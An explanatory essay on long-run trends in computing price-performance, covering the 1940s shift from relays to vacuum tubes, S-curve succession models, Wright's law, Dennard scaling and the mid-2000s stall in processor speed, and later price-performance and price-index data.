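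Relays alone had done little to improve price-performance. Per calculation, the Mark I was barely cheaper than a person working by hand, and the Bell Labs Model I of 1939 was more expensive. The table gives the switching technology of 12 machines from the 1940s. The six relay machines cost between $1,360 and $19,100 per million operations, and the six vacuum-tube machines between $12 and $758. A median for the whole decade mixes these two groups, so the 3.6-fold fall is a poor measure of how much vacuum tubes themselves contributed.

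After ENIAC, the gains came from more than switching speed. EDSAC, built at Cambridge in England, added at a seventh of ENIAC's rate, but it had 28 times as much memory and cost about a fifth as much to build. It was also a stored-program computer, which keeps its instructions in memory, so users could give it a new task without rewiring it. Nordhaus's rating includes the extra memory but not the time saved in setting up each job, so it probably understates the improvement over ENIAC.

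*Analysis and Trends* (1961), part of a survey by BRL, the US Army laboratory where ENIAC was installed, dates the widespread use of electronic computing from that installation. Manufacturers were delivering large electronic computers commercially by 1950 and had produced several thousand by 1961.

### How large the jump was

For the 1940s, the earlier growth rate needed to measure a jump is the weakest number in the record. The natural logarithm of the 3.6-fold gain is about 1.27. At Nordhaus's pre-war rate of 0.6% a year, a gain of that size represents

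1.27 / 0.006 ≈ 210 years of progress.

The series by Muehlhauser and Rieber, in which AI Impacts found a tenfold gain every 20 years before the 1940s, gives a very different answer. A 3.6-fold gain is 0.55 of a factor of ten, so at that rate it represents

0.55 × 20 ≈ 11 years of progress.

Nordhaus's growth rates imply that about 24 years separate the two medians, and measuring a jump requires subtracting the time that passed. The 1940s machines were nearly 190 years ahead of trend with his baseline, but about 13 years behind it with the other baseline, which means there was no jump.

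The uncertainty in Nordhaus's own estimate weakens the calculation nearly as much. At 2.6% a year, which is two standard errors above his estimate of 0.6%, the jump shrinks to about 25 years. If the true rate was zero, or if costs were rising as in the 2002 version, no amount of time at the earlier rate would have produced the gain.

Comparing only the cheapest machines does not help much, because the result depends too heavily on one machine. The lowest pre-war cost in the 2002 table is $889 per million operations, for the Adding Tabulator, a punched-card machine of 1907. The cost for the earliest machine listed, the Scheutz difference engine of 1857, is $6,800 per million operations, so the lowest cost had been falling by about 4% a year. EDSAC was about 60 years ahead of that trend in 1949. Without the 1907 machine, the lowest pre-war cost is $2,480, for the IBM Type 601 of 1933. The earlier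 rate then drops to 1.3% a year, and EDSAC is nearly 400 years ahead.

### What the early data can support

Nordhaus had data on 32 technologies from before 1940 but considered the performance and price figures reasonably reliable for only 12 of them. Estimates for some individual early machines differ by a factor of three, which is nearly as large as the whole fall in median cost in the 1940s.

The ratings also changed between versions. The 2002 version rated the VAX at about 27 million times the speed of a person with a pencil, and the 2007 version rated it at 150 million times. AI Impacts warns in its *Nordhaus hardware price performance dataset* (2018) that the values in the 2002 table appear to differ by orders of magnitude from those in other sources, a discrepancy it had not investigated. An error that affected every machine equally would not change the comparison between relays and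 tubes, but nobody has shown that such an error explains the discrepancy.

Prices from before and after the change in technology are also hard to compare. Manufacturers had made about 910,000 calculating machines by 1920, and these had ordinary market prices. ENIAC, which BRL counts among the "early and one-of-a kind machines", cost $487,000, and its design expense could not be spread over other copies. Comparing that figure with the price of a mass-produced calculator probably understates how much cheaper the new technology could make a calculation.

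The disagreement about pre-war progress is wider than any of these errors. Nordhaus thought that mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s had perhaps ten times the capability of a skilled clerk. Moravec (1998), in *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, estimated a thousandfold gain by 1940. The logarithmic growth rate then rose from almost nothing to 45% a year on Nordhaus's figures, but only doubled on Moravec's, from about 17% to 35%. Moravec's smaller increase could be part of a gradual acceleration.

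Even so, both sets of figures show much faster growth after the war. If price-performance had grown at Nordhaus's post-1945 rate for the 40 years before 1940, it would have risen about 66-million-fold. Even Moravec's estimate of the rise is more than 60,000 times smaller. Errors of a factor of three or five in the early ratings could completely change the size of a jump, but they could not remove such a large difference in growth rates.

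Nagy and colleagues also fitted curves with a breakpoint, but they explicitly declined to interpret their breakpoints as technological revolutions, and contrasted this with Nordhaus's reading. They quoted Jurvetson's warning that people can tell any story they like by choosing which segments to fit. The speed-up of 1985 supports their caution, since it was just as large and came with no new paradigm. The case for linking the 1940s break to vacuum tubes is better because it does not depend on the choice of segments. Among the 1940s machines whose technology Nordhaus recorded in his table, every vacuum-tube machine was cheaper per calculation than every relay machine.

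The data therefore support a lasting break in slope in the 1940s, probably with a jump of unknown size as vacuum tubes replaced relays. That jump alone does not explain the fast growth in the regression after 1945, because price-performance still rose by about 50% a year between two machines built after the switch to electronics. From EDSAC in 1949 to the CDC 6600, a transistor machine of 1964, the cost of a million operations fell from $12 to under three cents.

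## How successive technologies can produce a smooth curve

After 1945 the price-performance of computing kept rising even as vacuum tubes, and then separate transistors, were replaced. Kurzweil argued that every technology eventually levels off, and the next one builds on it and takes over. He called the result "a cascade of S-curves", according to *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), which puts his forecasts in historical context. A small model shows when such a cascade looks smooth and when it produces a jump.

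### A single technology

Let *P*ₖ(*t*) be the price-performance of technology *k* in year *t*. A common formula for an S-curve is the logistic,

*P*ₖ(*t*) = *L*ₖ / (1 + e^(−(*t* − *t*ₖ)/τ)).

- *L*ₖ is the ceiling, the highest level the technology can reach.
- *t*ₖ is the midpoint, the year in which it reaches half its ceiling.
- τ (tau) is a number of years that sets how slowly the technology matures.

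Biologists have long used curves of this kind to estimate the growth of populations, as *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of forecasting methods, points out. The logarithmic growth rate at any moment is

(1/τ) × (1 − *P*ₖ/*L*ₖ).

If τ is two years, a young technology grows at a logarithmic rate of 50% a year, or 65% in ordinary terms. The logarithmic rate is half as high when the technology reaches half its ceiling, and a tenth as high at 90% of the ceiling. On a logarithmic chart, the curve is therefore a steep straight line that gradually flattens. The S shape, with its slow start, appears only on an ordinary chart, where the early gains are too small to see.

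### The envelope

The envelope is the best price-performance available at each date, which is the maximum of *P*ₖ(*t*) over all the technologies. Suppose each ceiling is *r* times the previous one and each midpoint comes Δ years after the previous one. The whole pattern then repeats every Δ years at a level *r* times higher, so long-run growth is

ln(*r*) / Δ.

With *r* = 100 and Δ = 15 years, the average logarithmic growth rate is ln(*r*) / Δ = 4.605 / 15, or 0.307 per year. Price-performance therefore grows by an average of 36% a year and doubles every 2.3 years. With *r* = 10,000 and Δ = 30 years, the average is the same, but the path is much rougher. The table uses τ = 2 years for both.

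| | *r* = 100, Δ = 15 | *r* = 10,000, Δ = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Average doubling time | 2.3 years | 2.3 years |
| Old technology's level when the new one overtakes it | 94.5% of its ceiling | 99.7% of its ceiling |
| Stall: growth below 10% a year | 2.8 years in every 15 | 8.7 years in every 30 |
| Burst: growth above the long-run average | 8.4 years in every 15 | 17.5 years in every 30 |
| Greatest height above a straight line through the takeovers | 3.1-fold | 18-fold |

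A threefold wobble is hard to see on a chart that covers a century and many powers of ten, but an 18-fold wobble with stalls of almost nine years would be obvious.

How slowly each technology matures also makes a big difference. If τ in the first example is three years instead of two, a newcomer takes over when the old technology has reached only a third of its ceiling. Growth then rises from 25% to 39% a year at the takeover, and the envelope never gets more than 20% above the straight line. The smoothest envelope thus comes from technologies that lose their lead long before they run out, which is not how people usually describe the process. (In both examples τ has to stay below Δ / ln *r*, about 3.3 years. Above that value every newcomer would have been ahead from the beginning.)

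Kurzweil's S-curves get steeper from one technology to the next. In this model, steeper curves by themselves change the size of the wobble but not the long-run growth rate. Growth accelerates only if the ceilings rise by larger factors or new technologies arrive at shorter intervals. If the first interval were 15 years and each later one were 10% shorter than the one before, infinitely many successions would fit into 150 years, and price-performance would become infinite at the end of that period, as in hyperbolic growth.

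### Overtaking and jumping

A new technology that starts out worse than the incumbent must match it before overtaking it. The two are equal at the takeover, so the envelope changes slope there but does not jump. In the first example, growth rises sharply at that point, from 2.8% to 64% a year.

Inkjet printers had the lowest performance in their market when they appeared and became dominant through small, frequent improvements, according to *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012). One technology can also overtake another more than once. Liquid-crystal monitors first passed cathode-ray tubes in screen resolution in 1996, fell behind again for a few years, and moved ahead permanently in 2001.

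A jump occurs when the newcomer first goes on sale well above the incumbent, as vacuum-tube computers probably did in the 1940s. The envelope then rises at once by the ratio of the two. If the newcomer starts with a tenfold advantage over an incumbent that was on trend, at the growth rate of the first example, the jump is

ln(10) / 0.307 ≈ 7.5 years.

That is still short of the ten years AI Impacts requires for a moderate jump, which would take a 22-fold advantage at this rate.

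Secrecy or a late launch can create such an advantage without any unusual progress. In the first example, a company that kept the new technology in the laboratory for 4.9 years after it could have overtaken the old one would launch it with a tenfold lead. But the old technology would have barely improved in those years, so most of the jump would only return the envelope to its trend. Measured from the line through the takeovers, the jump would be 2.8 years. After the launch, the envelope would be the same as it would have been without the delay.

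### Why a successor might arrive on time

The formula doesn't make Δ regular. If new technologies appeared at random, some gaps between them would be very long, so something other than chance must affect when they arrive if the envelope is smooth.

One proposed reason is that immature technologies can earn money in niche markets, because customers differ in what they value and what they will pay. Adner and Levinthal (2001), in *Demand Heterogeneity and Technology Evolution*, argued that researchers had paid too little attention to demand, which affects the opportunities firms see and develop. Solar cells benefited from such a niche in the late 1950s, when the need to power satellites sped up research on them and cost mattered much less in space than on the ground. A niche lets a technology improve for years while it is still far too expensive for the main market, which is the overlap that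 the smooth version of the model requires.

Niches can also make the curve less smooth. Levinthal, as summarised by Sood and colleagues, argued that moving a technology into a new field often brings in far more research money and changes which qualities matter. The technology can then improve sharply just as it enters the larger market.

Another possible reason is that a slowdown in the old technology pushes investment towards new ones, which would help a successor arrive when people need it. The causation can also run the other way, since a technology may slow down because firms have moved their money elsewhere. Across 25 technologies, Sood and colleagues found that those with more competitors improved in smaller steps, with longer gaps between them, which fits the idea that rivals share a limited pool of resources. Firms also don't always invest in the right successor. General Motors spent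 more than a billion dollars on hydrogen fuel cells, but lithium-ion batteries made the big advance in the 2000s.

Chip makers have also coordinated their timing. They used Moore's law to plan their research and development cycles, according to *The real cost of sequencing*, a paper on the computing needs of genetics. An industry roadmap lists what chips should achieve in future years and which problems must be solved first. The timing matters because a finer manufacturing process is useless until its light sources, chemicals and design software are all ready. Moore suggested that the law led firms to invest heavily to reach the predicted performance before their competitors. A shared schedule discourages falling behind and gives suppliers little reason to be ready years early, so it should reduce both stalls and jumps.

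Roadmaps can't explain growth before Moore's 1965 forecast, however, and someone still has to pay for the work they schedule. The cost of building a chip factory doubles about every four years, a regularity known as Rock's law. Over 40 years that is a thousandfold increase, which the industry can afford only if its market also grows enormously.

The last explanation is that many small improvements average out. The price-performance of a computer depends on its processor, memory, cooling, connections and software, and each of these depends on many smaller improvements. Suppose a year's gain is the sum, in logarithms, of independent improvements of the same average size, each with a standard deviation equal to that average. With four improvements, the total typically varies from year to year by half its average, and with 100, by a tenth. Moore's 1975 breakdown of chip complexity is also a sum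 in logarithms, because it multiplies three factors.

Averaging does not smooth out a shortage or a financial crisis, because these affect many components at once. Also, a component that does not improve makes up a growing share of the total as the others improve. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, found that wind turbines had become about 4% cheaper each year while the other costs of building a wind farm had not fallen at all. They expect the cost of wind power to level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour. For solar power, both parts of the cost have fallen by about 12% a year, so they expect its exponential decline to continue. Similarly, if a tenth of a computer's running time comes from a part that never gets faster, improving everything else can make the computer at most ten times as fast.

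### Wright's law, an account without S-curves

In 1936 Theodore Wright observed that the cost of an aircraft fell by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubled. As a formula,

*c* = *a* × *X*^(−*w*),

where *c* is the cost of one unit, *X* the number produced so far, *a* a constant and *w* the rate of learning. A typical value is *w* = 0.32, which makes the 200th unit 20% cheaper than the 100th. No ceilings or successions appear in the formula.

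The researcher Sahal pointed out that Wright's law can produce steady exponential progress. If cumulative production grows at a logarithmic rate *g*, cost falls at the rate *w* × *g*. To match the 36% yearly gain of the first example with *w* = 0.32, cumulative production would have to grow 2.6-fold every year. If each doubling halved the cost (*w* = 1), cumulative production would need to grow only 36% a year.

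In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared Wright's law with several rivals on 62 technologies, including computer memory, chemicals and beer. They fitted each formula to the data up to a given year, predicted the later costs, and repeated this for every possible starting year. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, followed closely by Moore's law in its general form, in which costs fall exponentially over time. The two were hard to tell apart because production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case.

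Forecasts that assume cost falls steadily with time differ from those based on Wright's law, which ties cost to cumulative production, when production growth slows. Baumgärtner and Farmer forecast that solar power will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 if cost keeps falling with time, and $12 to $15 under Wright's law with plausible rates of construction. They regard the choice between the two laws as an open question.

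*The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) derives such a law from trial and error. In the model, engineers try random designs for one component, whose cost lies between 0 and 1, and keep a design only if it is cheaper. When the current cost is *c*, a random design has a probability *c* of being cheaper, and a successful one halves the cost on average. Successes therefore become rarer as the cost falls. After *t* attempts the average cost is 1/(1 + *t*), so it falls to a tenth after nine attempts and a hundredth after 99.

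Real components affect one another. If each change alters the costs of *d* components together, a new design is adopted only if it lowers their combined cost. The total cost then falls in proportion to *t*^(−1/(γ*d*)), where *t* is the number of attempts and γ measures how hard a single component is to improve. When γ*d* is 3, each doubling of attempts cuts the cost by about 20%, close to the typical figure for real products.

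In the same model, progress is smooth if several components share the slowest rate of improvement, because their ups and downs average out. In one simulation, a single component could improve only when at least four parts changed at once, while the next slowest needed changes to two. The slowest component came to dominate the total cost, which then stayed flat for long periods and fell in large, rare steps. Engineers could check in advance, from the design, whether several components share the slowest rate and the averaging argument therefore applies.

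In an appendix to their 2011 study of accelerating trends, Nagy and colleagues suggested a different mechanism, in which each record-breaking innovation has many requirements and arrives when the last of them is complete. Under some assumptions about how costs add up, the distribution of completion times determines how performance changes over time. Depending on the distribution, growth can be exponential, hyperbolic or slower. The mechanism shows that many small delays can produce a smooth curve, but because it allows all three kinds of growth, it does not explain why the curve should be exponential.

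Under Wright's law, smooth growth in production leads to smoothly falling costs, but the law doesn't explain why production grew smoothly, and falling costs are themselves one reason people buy more. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) notes that Wright studied better manufacturing of a fixed design, whereas Moore looked at a series of new designs. When researchers apply Wright's formula to a whole industry, however, the data include replacements of one design by another, so this explanation is not entirely separate from succession.

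Rockets show how important those replacements can be. In *From Sputnik to Starship*, Terzi and Nicoli (2026) collected data on more than 4,400 launches and found that the cost of putting a kilogram into orbit fell by 21.2% with each doubling of the cumulative payload. They then separated the effect of learning within a family of rockets from the effect of payload shifting to cheaper families. Before 1995, the shifts accounted for the whole decline, while costs within families rose. After 1995, costs within families fell too, but the shifts still contributed more to the decline.

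### Irregular steps

The rocket data also show that a better technology is not always ready to take over from an old one. The average launch cost fell from $87,000 per kilogram in 1960 to about $20,000 in the early 1970s, rose slightly when the giant Saturn V retired, and then hardly changed until the early 1990s.

In *The S-Curve of Technological Evolution*, Sood and Tellis (2004) tested whether S-curves describe the performance of products from 23 technologies. They concluded that improvement is sporadic, with long periods of no progress followed by large gains. For example, gas-discharge lighting stagnated for years and lost its lead to arc-discharge lighting, then after almost 20 years improved so much that it regained the lead.

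In the 2012 study, Sood and colleagues built a model in which performance stays flat for a while, rises in a step, and then stays flat again. They hid the last five years of data for each of 25 technologies and compared how well several models predicted it. In the versions that used only past performance, the median error on a logarithmic scale was 0.20 for the step model, 0.27 for the logistic and 0.45 for the exponential. Predicting no change gave an error of 0.24, lower than any of the smooth curves.

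This is strong evidence against treating a single technology as a smooth S-curve over a few years, but weaker evidence against a smooth envelope over decades. The data record the best product on sale, so even steady research appears as a series of steps, one per launch. How smooth the curve looks depends more on the size of those steps. For magnetic storage, the model's average step was a 42% gain after 1.25 years, which would look almost straight on a chart covering a century. For optical disks, it was a 3.6-fold gain after nearly 11 years. Progress in one technology can also fill gaps in another's, as arc lamps did while gas-discharge lamps were not improving. The study measured qualities such as light per watt and screen resolution, not what buyers paid, so its results apply only indirectly to price-performance.

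### Choosing the S-curves afterwards

Jurvetson's warning about picking segments to suit a story applies especially here, because almost any rising line can be fitted with enough S-curves. A series of five S-curves has 15 parameters, three for each curve, while a plain exponential has two. Under the Bayesian information criterion, which Nagy and colleagues used, the 13 extra parameters add a penalty of 51 points when the model is fitted to 50 data points, so the S-curves would have to fit much better than the exponential to justify them.

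The boundaries between technologies can also be drawn in different ways. Integrated circuits have been used as microprocessors since 1971. If a new technology takes over every 15 years, there should have been three or four successors since then. A defender of the theory can treat the whole period as one exceptionally long S-curve, or divide it by type of transistor or manufacturing method to get the expected number.

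Ceilings are just as hard to identify while a technology is still improving. Optical lithography, which uses light to print patterns on chips, once seemed to be levelling off, but the researcher Rebecca Henderson found in 1995 that the flattening had not lasted. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) cites this case in arguing that individual technologies improve exponentially in the long run. If that is right, explaining a smooth trend may not require a succession of technologies.

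A recent dispute about AI shows how easily a series can seem to level off at its end. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, measured the length of tasks that models could complete half the time and found that it had doubled every seven months since 2019. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to the same kind of data, ending in November 2025, and put its midpoint in June 2025. A logistic curve can at most double after its midpoint, and AI systems went well beyond that limit in 2026.

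Ge and colleagues also proposed multiplying S-curves together instead of taking the maximum, because reasoning methods add to the abilities of the underlying model rather than replacing it. The technologies' growth rates then add up. While five similar technologies are young, the logarithm of performance grows five times as fast as it would with one, and as each matures, a fifth of that growth disappears. Steady growth therefore requires a regular supply of new technologies, as it does when technologies replace one another. Without them, the curve bends downwards on a logarithmic chart.

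### What would refute the theory

The envelope formula is true by definition, because it takes the best performance among the technologies on sale at any time. The claim that saturation and replacement produce the long-run trend could be wrong, and to test it, researchers would have to list the technologies and estimate their ceilings from physical limits before seeing how performance develops.

The theory would fail if leading technologies kept growing at the long-run rate up to those ceilings, or went past them. It would also fail if growth did not speed up when one technology overtook another. A newcomer can overtake from below only if it is improving faster than the incumbent, so the envelope must steepen at that point. If the largest accelerations usually came midway through a technology's time in the lead, something other than succession would be driving the trend. Nordhaus's 1985 speed-up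 is one such case if the microprocessor counts as a single technology. If leading technologies often reached their ceilings decades before any successor was ready, as rockets seem to have done after Apollo, the model could still hold, but the claim that successions are well timed would be false.

The test is hardest to apply where the theory produces the smoothest curves, because the changes in growth are smaller there. A takeover that raised growth from 2.8% to 64% a year would stand out in almost any dataset, but a rise from 25% to 39%, as in the smoothest example, could easily go unnoticed in data as noisy as the early records of computing.

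## Transistor shrinking and the mid-2000s stall in processor speed

No technology has replaced integrated circuits since the 1970s, so progress has come mainly from making their transistors smaller. Until the early 2000s, smaller transistors were also faster. Clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second, rose from 25 million (25 MHz) in 1985 to 3 billion (3 GHz) in 2002. In conference slides, Thompson (2020) extended that trend to 2018 and got about 270 GHz. Actual processors in 2018 ran at about 4 GHz, with six processing units on the chip instead of one.

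### Dennard scaling

Since the mid-1980s, most processors have used CMOS circuits, which draw little power except when their output changes, while earlier circuits drew it all the time. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) estimates that the switch to CMOS cut the power needed for a computation more than 30-fold.

Each change of output uses energy proportional to *C* × *V*², where *V* is the supply voltage and *C* is the capacitance, the electric charge it takes to raise the circuit by one volt. The heat from a square millimetre of chip is then proportional to

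*N* × *C* × *f* × *V*²,

where *N* is the number of gates in that area (a gate is a small circuit that performs one logical step) and *f* is the clock frequency.

In 1974 the engineer Robert Dennard and his colleagues worked out what happens if a manufacturer divides all the dimensions and voltages of a transistor by the same factor, κ. This factor was typically about 1.4 for each new generation of chips.

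- Each gate takes up 1/κ² of its former area, so *N* rises by κ².
- The wires between gates get shorter, so *C* falls by κ.
- A gate's delay is proportional to voltage times capacitance divided by current. All three fall by κ, so the delay also falls by κ and *f* can rise by κ.
- *V* falls by κ, so *V*² falls by κ².

The Council's later report, *The New Global Ecosystem in Advanced Computing* (2012), gives the product as

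κ² × (1/κ) × κ × (1/κ)² = 1.

As transistors shrank, heat per unit of area stayed constant. Each generation of chips had twice as many gates as the last, and they ran 1.4 times as fast, so a chip could do 2.8 times as much computing for the same power and roughly the same cost.

In practice, processors became hotter anyway. Manufacturers kept the supply at 5 volts through the late 1980s and early 1990s, even as transistors shrank. Designers also raised clock speeds faster than transistors improved, by splitting the work into shorter steps. A clock tick lasted 60 to 90 gate delays at the end of the 1980s, but only 12 to 25 by 2003–04. This used a lot of energy. Adjusted for better manufacturing, Intel's Pentium 4 was about six times as fast as its older i486 but used 23 times as much power.

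### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on when the voltage at its control terminal passes a threshold. The supply voltage has to stay well above the threshold for fast switching, so lowering the supply voltage required lowering the threshold too. But a transistor below its threshold is never completely off, because a few electrons always have enough thermal energy to cross the barrier that blocks the rest. The National Research Council estimates that this leakage current rises about tenfold for every 100 millivolts taken off the threshold.

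Threshold voltages, at which transistors switch on, were once around 800 millivolts, and leakage was negligible. Cutting the threshold to 300 millivolts would increase leakage about 100,000-fold. When manufacturers reached features of 130 and then 90 nanometres, leakage began to affect the whole chip's power use, and the threshold and supply voltages almost stopped falling. The National Research Council's slides presenting its study (2011) give a minimum threshold of 200 to 300 millivolts for a good switch and a supply voltage at least three times that. Colder transistors leak less, but outside large computing centres the cost of refrigeration usually outweighs the benefit.

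The table compares one generation of shrinking with and without the fall in voltage, for κ = 1.4.

| Change per generation | Voltage falls by κ | Voltage stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Gates per unit of area | κ² = 2 | κ² = 2 |
| Clock frequency | κ = 1.4 | κ = 1.4 |
| Energy per change of output | 1/κ³ = 0.36 | 1/κ = 0.7 |
| Power per gate | 1/κ² = 0.5 | 1 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | κ² = 2 |

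If the voltage stays fixed, a new generation of chip running at its full speed gives off twice as much heat per unit of area as the previous one. To stay within the old heat limit, it could use only half its area, which would cut the gain from the new generation from 2.8-fold to 1.4-fold. Running more gates at the old clock speed gives the same 1.4-fold gain.

The Council put the limit for cooling a processor with air at about 130 watts, and chips were close to it by the early 2000s. The latest edition of the standard textbook on processor design, Hennessy, Patterson and Kozyrakis's *Computer Architecture* (2025), gives a higher figure, 300 watts, as an example of a limit for an air-cooled chip. But a single doubling of power makes up for only one generation of the lost scaling.

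### Growth in processor performance

The textbook's opening chapter, *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* (2026), tracks the best single-chip performance on SPEC's integer tests from 1978 to about 2022.

| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1986 | 25% | 3.1 years |
| 1986–2003 | 52% | 1.7 years |
| 2003–2011 | 23% | 3.3 years |
| 2011–2015 | just under 12% | 6.1 years |
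| Since 2015 | 9% | 8 years |

If growth had continued at 52% a year after 2003, processors in 2022 would have been about 190 times as fast as they actually were. However, the rate for 2003–2011 is close to the one before 1986, so the 17 fast years from 1986 to 2003 look like the exception. Hennessy and his co-authors attribute those years to better designs as well as better transistors. Simpler instruction sets left room for caches (small, fast memories on the chip) and for executing several instructions at once. Better technology alone would have given growth of about 35% a year, so by 2003 processors were 7.5 times as fast as they would have been without the better designs. The design improvements also help to explain the 1985 speed-up that Nordhaus found.

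Design improvements were running out at about the same time as voltage reductions. Hennessy (2019), in *The End of Moore's Law & Faster General Purpose Computing*, describes a processor that starts four instructions per clock tick and handles each in 15 stages, so about 60 are in progress at once. Roughly 15 of these are branches, where the next instruction depends on a result not yet known, so the processor has to guess. For a 90% chance that all 15 guesses are right, each must be right about 99.3% of the time. A wrong guess wastes the work done after it and the energy used for that work.

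The textbook's recent rates probably overstate the gains for a single thread, a sequence of instructions that must run one after another. Since 2007, the fastest results have come from software that automatically splits the test programs across several processing units. *A look back at single threaded CPU performance* (2012), a blog post, quotes the Nvidia scientist Bill Dally as saying he had predicted growth of 19% a year but found it was closer to 5%.

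The growth rate since 2015 also depends on the end date. Thompson gives only 4% a year for 2015–2018. If that figure and the textbook's 9% measure the same thing, growth must have recovered to about 13% a year between 2018 and 2022. Extra processing units may explain some of the recovery, since the chips in the textbook's chart went from four units to eight over roughly those years.

### Several cores and Amdahl's law

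In 2004 Intel cancelled its projects for faster single processors and turned to chips with several cores, each of which is a complete processor. Slower, simpler cores use less energy per instruction, so a chip can do more total work within the same power limit. Adding cores can also make better use of extra transistors. According to the National Research Council, doubling the transistors in one core raises its performance by only about 50%, while doubling the number of cores can double the performance of a program that divides perfectly among them.

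Few programs do. Amdahl's law gives the speed-up from *n* cores when a fraction *s* of the work has to run in sequence:

speed-up = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*).

Suppose a job takes 100 minutes on one core and 10 of those minutes are work that cannot be split between cores. With eight cores it takes 10 + 90/8 = 21.3 minutes, which is 4.7 times as fast. With 64 cores it takes 11.4 minutes, or 8.8 times as fast. Going from eight cores to 64 therefore less than doubles the speed, and the job takes at least 10 minutes however many cores are used.

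Multicore processors also made more work for programmers. Earlier processors automatically found instructions to run in parallel, so old software ran faster on each new machine. To use several cores, programmers usually have to restructure the program. Herb Sutter's 2004 article "The Free Lunch Is Over" described the change.

### Dark silicon

Adding cores does not remove the power limit. As long as the energy each transistor uses falls more slowly than its size, a growing share of the chip has to stay off or run slowly. Engineers call the part that stays off dark silicon.

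Hennessy illustrates this with a 24-core Intel processor that ran at 2.2 GHz within a 165-watt limit. One core running alone could reach 3.4 GHz, but running all 24 at that speed would have taken 255 watts. He estimated that a 64-core chip made on a later 7-nanometre process would need 250 watts to run every core at 4 GHz.

| Power limit | Cores that can run | Share of cores left dark |
|---|---|---|
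| 180 watts | 46 of 64 | 28% |
| 200 watts | 51 of 64 | 20% |
| 220 watts | 56 of 64 | 12.5% |

These are projections, and the share of a chip that stays dark depends partly on the designer's choices. Lowering the clock speed lets more cores run at once, as in the 24-core chip, which kept all its cores active at 2.2 GHz. Whether cores are left dark or run more slowly, buyers lose some of the benefit of the extra transistors they paid for.

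### Transistor counts and cost per transistor

Transistor counts kept growing long after clock speeds stalled. *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* lists an Intel processor with 42 million transistors in 2001 and one with 1.17 billion in 2010, a doubling about every 1.9 years. Clock speed rose from 1.5 to 3.3 GHz over the same nine years, with nearly all of the gain in the first few.

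Later growth was slower. From the 2010 Intel chip, with 1.17 billion transistors, to Apple's M2 in 2022, with 20 billion, the count doubled about every 2.9 years. The textbook calculates that Moore's law would have led to 106 billion by 2022, about five times the M2's count. The size of that gap depends on the dates and the chip. Doubling every two years from 2010 gives only 75 billion by 2022, and the M2, a laptop chip, was hardly the largest that manufacturers could make.

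For price-performance, the cost of each transistor matters more than the number on a chip. That cost is the price of processing a given area of silicon divided by the number of working transistors in it. If a new manufacturing process doubles the density but raises the price per area by 40%, each transistor becomes 30% cheaper. If the price per area also doubles, each transistor costs the same as before, even though Moore's law still holds. Hennessy stated on a 2019 lecture slide that improvement in the cost per transistor was slowing faster than growth in transistor counts, because of the cost of factories. This fits Rock's law, but a remark on a slide does not establish how costs changed from one manufacturing process to the next.

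### Did price-performance slow too?

According to Thompson's figures, annual growth in processor performance per dollar slowed from 48% between 1994 and 2004 to 29% between 2004 and 2008, and then to 8% between 2008 and 2013. Growth from 2004 to 2013 averaged about 17% a year.

The most detailed series comes from Coyle and Hampton of the Bennett Institute in Cambridge, who extended Nordhaus's work to 2022. They matched SPEC scores to the launch prices of processors and adjusted for inflation. SPEC's speed score measures how quickly a computer finishes one task, while its rate score measures how many tasks it completes in a given time, so the rate score reflects the full benefit of extra cores.

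Their table labels the rates as percentages, but they are changes in base-10 logarithms. An entry of 19.5 means the logarithm of cost fell by 0.195 in a year, which is a 57% rise in price-performance. The table below converts their figures to ordinary yearly growth in price-performance.

| Measure | 2000–05 | 2005–15 | 2015–22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers, rate | 80% | 29% | 12% |
| Whole numbers, speed | 29% | 15% | 6% |
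| Floating point, rate | 82% | 27% | 10% |
| Floating point, speed | 43% | 21% | −13% |
| Average of the four | 57% | 23% | 3% |
| Official chip price index | 6% | 5% | 3% |

Coyle and Hampton conclude that the fall in the cost of computing has slowed only since the mid-2010s. This fits the rate scores before adjusting for price, which grew at roughly their earlier pace until about 2015, but not the cost series, where average growth fell by more than half after 2005. The slowdown is statistically significant for every measure except whole-number speed.

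The 3% for the last period is less reliable because it depends heavily on the floating-point speed score, by which buyers got less for their money each year. Without that score, the average is about 9%. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and other heavy computing may have raised the price of suitable processors, and chip shortages after 2020 may have raised it further. The sample is also mostly powerful servers, and its prices come from retail listings and volunteer-run databases, so it may not represent what ordinary buyers paid.

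### The official price index and its critics

The official US index for this group of semiconductor products shows slow, fairly steady progress and barely any slowdown, because it missed most of the earlier fast growth. It implies that a dollar bought about 2.3 times as much in 2015 as in 2000, compared with 75 times as much in the Bennett Institute's average. After 2015 the two show almost the same growth.

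The comparison is rough, since the index also covers wafers and heat sinks, but the problem of measuring quality extends beyond this index. If a new chip costs the same as the old one and is twice as fast, the statistician has to record that the price has halved. A common method estimates what buyers pay for each technical feature. Nordhaus rejected this method because it relies on a fixed list of features, while the features that determine performance keep changing. Coyle and Hampton report that the economist David Byrne found that roughly half of US investment in electronic equipment is measured with price indexes that have little or no research behind their quality adjustments.

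Byrne and his colleagues also built an index that counts the transistors on chips of different types. It shows a smaller boom in the 1990s and a milder slowdown from the late 2000s than the official figures do, so the whole record looks smoother. But this method assumes that a transistor added in 2010 was as useful to the user as one added in 1995, which was no longer true for many programs after Dennard scaling ended.

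### How large the break was

Clock speed nearly stopped growing after 2002. By Thompson's figures, it grew by 33% a year from 1985 to 2002 and by about 2% a year from 2002 to 2018. Extending the earlier trend for ten years would have given a speed about 14 times too high. Muehlhauser and Rieber point out that Kurzweil made this mistake in his 2005 chart of clock speeds, because he took its projection to 2016 from an industry roadmap published in 2002.

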